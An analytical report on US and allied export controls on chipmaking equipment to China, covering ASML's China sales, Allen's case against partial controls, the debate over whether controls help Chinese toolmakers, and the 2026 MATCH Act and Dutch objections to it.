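ASML's sales to China did not fall as early as the company expected. In 2024 its chief executive expected China to provide "a bit over 25%" of machine sales in 2025. TrendForce (2025) reported a share of 27% in each of the first two quarters, but it rose to 42% in the third. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in October the chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, spoke of a "very high cycle in China" and expected "more reasonable business" the following year. ASML (2025) forecast that Chinese demand in 2026 would be "significantly lower" than in 2024 or 2025.

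China's share of ASML's machine sales then fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Indian think tank Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). It was 14% in the second quarter, TrendForce (2026) reported. In October 2026 Dassen still expected China to account for about 20% of the year's total sales, including services, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

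These percentages make the fall look larger than it was, because demand for AI chips greatly increased ASML's sales elsewhere. The table below multiplies China's share by ASML's total sales. The 2024 total is a forecast from October of that year (ASML, 2024).

| ASML | 2024 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | about €28 billion | €44 billion to €45 billion |
| China's share | 36% | about 20% |
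| Sales to China | about €10 billion | about €9 billion |
| Sales elsewhere | about €18 billion | about €36 billion |

Sales to China fell by only a little over a tenth, while sales elsewhere roughly doubled. ASML's Chinese business remained far larger than before the surge. It sold China about €2 billion of machines in 2022 and €6.4 billion in 2023. The later figures include services, so the comparison is inexact, but services could not account for most of the difference.

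A drop of that size is weak evidence that early buying was the main explanation. If Chinese fabs had mostly been buying machines years ahead of need, ASML's sales to them should have fallen much further by 2026. ASML's forecasts suggest new demand instead. In July 2026 ASML raised its forecast for total sales but kept China's share at about 20%, so its expected sales to China rose too. Most of the increase came from Chinese makers of logic chips, according to *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* ("ASML expects China to account for about 20% of net sales in 2026") (Ning, 2026). *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that new Chinese fabs would support demand in 2027 and beyond.

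A weaker form of Allen's explanation could survive this test. In October 2026 the US Congress was considering further limits on DUV sales, so Chinese fabs still had a reason to buy early, and the larger fall may not have come yet. That makes the explanation hard to disprove while the threat of new controls continues. The fall that did occur may also have had a cause other than early buying. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan all tightened their rules between September 2024 and January 2025, which could have reduced sales by itself. Chinese competition is a less likely cause in ASML's case, because the Select Committee found in 2025 that no Chinese company had a commercially viable DUV machine. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron face more capable Chinese rivals, so their sales may have followed a different course.

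### How much the gaps added

American companies made more than half of the $38 billion in sales. ASML sold about €10 billion, or roughly $11 billion at 2024 exchange rates. Tokyo Electron sold about $5.8 billion, based on its $1.23 billion of sales to already restricted firms, which made up 21.3% of its Chinese revenue. That leaves about $21 billion for the American companies, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA.

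Sales by the allied companies did grow faster. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from China at least doubled between 2022 and 2024, judging by the Select Committee's figures, while the three American companies' revenue from China rose by perhaps $6 billion, or about 40%. Part of the difference could come from the weaker allied rules. Part of it comes from ASML's old orders, and because China could buy immersion machines only from ASML and Nikon. But a large part of the $15 billion increase went to the American companies, which the gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules did not help.

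By a rough estimate, the lack of Dutch and Japanese end-user controls accounts for at most a little over a quarter of the rise in China's tool spending from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.2 billion of tools to firms that were already on American lists. If the Netherlands and Japan had blocked all of those sales, and no other supplier had replaced them, China would have spent about $34 billion that year, and the increase since 2022 would have been about $11 billion instead of $15 billion. The true share is probably smaller, because American officials themselves licensed many sales to listed firms.

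Two other gaps are harder to measure. The machines that ASML delivered before the Dutch began refusing licences added less than €1 billion to its 2023 sales, if Wennink's 10% to 15% is a share of value. They had little effect on the 2024 total. Sales of the NXT:1980i to unlisted fabs could matter more, but neither ASML nor the Committee has published their value, and matching American rules would not have stopped most of them.

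A much larger share of revenue came from firms that the United States listed late. At four of the five toolmakers, firms on an American list by February 2025 accounted for 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. Even if the Netherlands and Japan had copied the American rules exactly in 2023, many of these firms could have kept buying until the United States listed them.

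## What the purchases changed, and the dispute over tighter controls

Most of the capacity Chinese fabs added with these tools was for legacy chips, and their capacity for advanced logic chips grew only a little. In September 2024 the research firm Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for tools and materials, according to Allen's CSIS paper.

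### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines by multiple patterning. Because of the extra passes, it needs more lithography machines than a fab with EUV to produce the same number of working chips.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum. Allen reported in 2025 that Huawei had also used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Huawei's total output is therefore an unreliable guide to what SMIC can make with imported tools.

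The slow growth of advanced capacity is the best evidence that the controls still had an effect, because China was buying record amounts of equipment and had strong reasons to expand. Smuggling is further evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Buyers would have less reason to take that risk if Chinese fabs could supply enough comparable chips. However, advanced chips are hard to make anywhere, so China might have expanded slowly even with fewer restrictions.

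### Allen's case against partial controls

Critics of export controls often argue that they push China to replace foreign tools. Allen answers that China had decided to do so long before. A government plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a technical roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme, published in September 2015, set targets for tools:

| Target for Chinese toolmakers | Deadline |
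|---|---|
| Supply 50% of process equipment for 90 to 32 nm | Before 2020 |
| Supply 50% of 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 |
| Supply 30% of process equipment for 20 to 14 nm | Before 2025 |
| Produce immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 |
| Produce EUV machines | Before 2030 |

China missed at least the target for immersion machines, since it still had no commercially viable DUV machine in 2025.

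Chinese toolmakers nevertheless grew quickly, both before and after the American controls. Research spending by the eight largest listed companies rose steeply from 2015, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. They still had only 3.2% of world tool sales in 2023. Allen says these figures do not fit a simple story in which export controls caused a boom. He suggests that growth slowed either because the 2022 and 2023 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice, or because Chinese fabs spent their money stockpiling foreign tools instead, but he accepts that the data cannot show which is right. The figures also leave out Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.

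Allen then compares chip tools with other industries. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. Allen concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of controls does. The comparison shows that China can catch up without controls to provoke it, but not how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown without US controls.

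The dispute also concerns where American companies make their tools. In 2021 the three largest sold China 1.6 times as much equipment as the United States exported there, and by 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Allen's industry sources say much of this shift to production abroad began as a legal way around rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told analysts that a new rule would affect the tools the company made in California, but that it also had plants in Israel and Singapore. However, the ratio had been rising since 2016, and companies may also have moved production to be closer to their Asian customers.

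Allen concludes from this that "half measures incur nearly all of the costs" of strict controls but bring few of the strategic benefits. A partial rule still alarms Chinese buyers and encourages American firms to move factories abroad, while Chinese fabs get many of the tools anyway.

The evidence on factories supports him, since a rule that covers only exports from the United States can eliminate American jobs without keeping a tool out of China. But "nearly all" goes too far, because American toolmakers still sold about $21 billion of equipment and services to China in fiscal 2024, and much stricter controls would put a large part of that at risk. Allen thinks other customers would make up for lost sales, because the world needs the same number of chips wherever fabs make them. He quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who said in July 2024 that the company modelled worldwide demand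 for wafers rather than Chinese demand. That reasoning suits ASML, which has little competition, but Lam could permanently lose Chinese orders to a Chinese maker of etching tools.

### The submarine analogy

Allen also asks what China would do if the United States offered it unlimited nuclear submarines. By the critics' logic, the sales would pay for American research and reduce China's incentive to build its own. Allen thinks China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it would never trust the offer to last.

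The analogy fits the Chinese government, whose goal of self-sufficiency did not depend on American policy, but it fits companies less well. A navy is a single state buyer, whereas dozens of fabs choose tools partly on price and reliability. Their orders give toolmakers the revenue and experience they need to improve. American policy can change those choices, as when YMTC began a campaign to replace American suppliers after the United States had cut off ZTE. The submarine case also assumes that the danger of the sale far outweighs the income from it, but the two sides dispute whether that is true of a tool that makes 28 nm car chips.

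### Do controls help Chinese toolmakers?

CSIS published an opposing view in November 2024. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese fabs "design out" American suppliers, replacing them with suppliers from China or from third countries such as Japan. American toolmakers then have less revenue for research and lose their technological lead. The authors recommend limiting further unilateral controls and offering allies new incentives to join multilateral ones. Applied Materials, which sells tools to China, helped fund the work.

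Allen's main answer is that American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, which would be unlikely if Chinese buyers were rejecting American tools wholesale. Even so, the three American companies' share of the five largest toolmakers' Chinese sales fell from roughly two thirds in fiscal 2022 to about 55% in fiscal 2024. Much of that shift came from ASML's lithography sales, so the decline is weak evidence that Chinese fabs were designing out American tools. If fabs were buying early, strong sales could also have concealed plans to switch suppliers later.

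Both CSIS papers describe rules that bind only American companies as costly and favor controls that allies share, but they differ on what the United States should do when allies refuse. Reinsch and his co-authors would hold back, while Allen thinks China will pursue self-sufficiency regardless and wants to make that as expensive and complicated as possible.

ASML makes a similar objection, repeatedly calling the latest American proposal a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) ("US plans to tighten chip-equipment exports to China; Dutch parliament backs ASML"). Allen would reply that China set its target for immersion machines in 2015, when it could still buy them freely. Continued sales clearly did not persuade China to give up on lithography. Allen also cites a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that an employee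 who stole ASML's secrets later worked for Huawei.

But a ban would give a Chinese lithography company customers who had no other supplier, even if its machines were much worse than ASML's. The benefit to Chinese toolmakers would depend on the type of tool. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates Chinese etching and deposition tools as at or near the level needed for advanced chips, and Chinese lithography as far behind. Tighter controls are therefore more likely to help Chinese rivals take orders away from Lam or Tokyo Electron than from ASML, at least for some years.

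American controls did not start China's drive to make its own tools, and American sales there had not collapsed by 2024, but the evidence does not show whether the controls sped up the drive. Allen himself says that they increased Chinese companies' and officials' desire for domestic tools, but that desire alone is not enough to build working ones.

### New rules since December 2024

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have all tightened their rules since late 2024, without closing the main gaps between them. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which removed some of the advantage of shipping from Malaysia or Singapore. But the extension exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so it did not cover Dutch and Japanese companies' factories at home.

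The Netherlands and Japan added items to their export control lists in 2025. New Dutch licence requirements for certain measuring and inspection equipment began in April, and Japan's additions took effect in May. Neither country adopted American-style restrictions on services or a ban on all tool sales to China's main advanced chipmakers.

In October 2025 the Select Committee called for controls on all of China instead of mainly on particular companies. A China-wide rule does not depend on officials identifying the right buyers in time, but it also blocks sales to fabs that make only legacy chips.

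BIS first tried a narrower remedy, the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule would have made it harder to buy through an unlisted subsidiary, but it would not have covered firms with other kinds of ties to Huawei. BIS suspended it that November, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

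BIS issued a substantial rule in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a measure largely about AI chips, including Chinese companies' use of them in foreign data centres.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

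A revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month. It would require American officials to identify "key chokepoint" tools, which are tools that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The officials would then ask allied governments to match American controls on these tools. If any government had not done so after 240 days, the United States would have to impose the controls itself on exports from that country. It could claim authority over any foreign-made tool with any controlled American content, and the text suggests removing the existing exemptions for allies.

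The bill addresses most of the gaps in the allied rules:

| Gap | April 2026 House text |
|---|---|
| Unlisted Chinese fabs can buy node-agnostic tools | Licence required for chokepoint tools throughout China, with a presumption of denial |
| Allies do not ban sales to named chipmakers | Ban on supplying advanced fabs and certain named companies |
| Allies let suppliers sell parts to Chinese toolmakers | Chinese toolmakers treated in the same way as advanced fabs |
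| Dutch and Japanese engineers can service machines in advanced fabs | Licence required for servicing, including remote help and software updates |

Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt from the China-wide controls. The text also says that the Act does not direct officials to impose unilateral controls where allied rules would have a weaker practical effect. On paper, that meets the objection that American companies lose business while their competitors keep selling.

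The delay is a weakness because it would give Chinese fabs about eight months to buy tools before the deadline, longer than the notice they had in 2023. The Commerce Secretary could add up to 60 days. The Secretary would have to report what officials were doing to prevent stockpiling during an extension, but the bill does not require them to prevent it during the first 240 days.

Servicing may matter more than new sales, because it affects machines that China already has. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and replace worn parts, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts that production would halt, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the fabs, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts. Lithography would be the hardest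 to keep running, though a Chinese company might replace some light sources. Chinese fabs would keep the machines they had, and legacy production would be easier to sustain than advanced production, so Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was too confident when he said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

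### The Dutch objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set out his government's position in written answers to a member of parliament on 12 May 2026 (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, "Appendix to the Proceedings"). He objected mainly that the United States would decide what a Dutch company may export from the Netherlands. The bill would also replace the Dutch case-by-case review with a presumption against every licence for China. Sjoerdsma warned of lost revenue, a weaker market position and less predictable conditions for trade and investment.

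The government does not dispute that advanced chip technology poses security risks. In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against the bill. On the same trip he signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. He told reporters that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

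ASML could also face penalties from both sides. Sjoerdsma (2026) explained to parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign companies that help enforce another country's extraterritorial laws, but he would not speculate about whether China would use it. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That would be most of ASML's business in China, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

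ChinaTalk compares the dispute with President Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the work to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to cause less damage, because negotiations have gone on for years and the allies have already accepted some use of the FDPR. But the American rules that the Netherlands accepted mostly spared exports from Dutch territory, and the bill would end that arrangement.

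### Progress in Congress

The House committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the think tank American Compass. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it. Faisal describes him as the last legislator whose approval was needed.

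The version under discussion in December gave allies 150 days again. Negotiators had also softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban. The difference may be small in practice, because the April House text also required a licence, which the Dutch government understood officials would normally refuse. If the final law does not specify how officials should review applications, the sitting president could allow most servicing or almost none.

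The bill still faced opposition after Scott's approval. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might not be ready in time for the defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for further restrictions on China. Sjoerdsma was returning to Washington that week to try to stop the bill.
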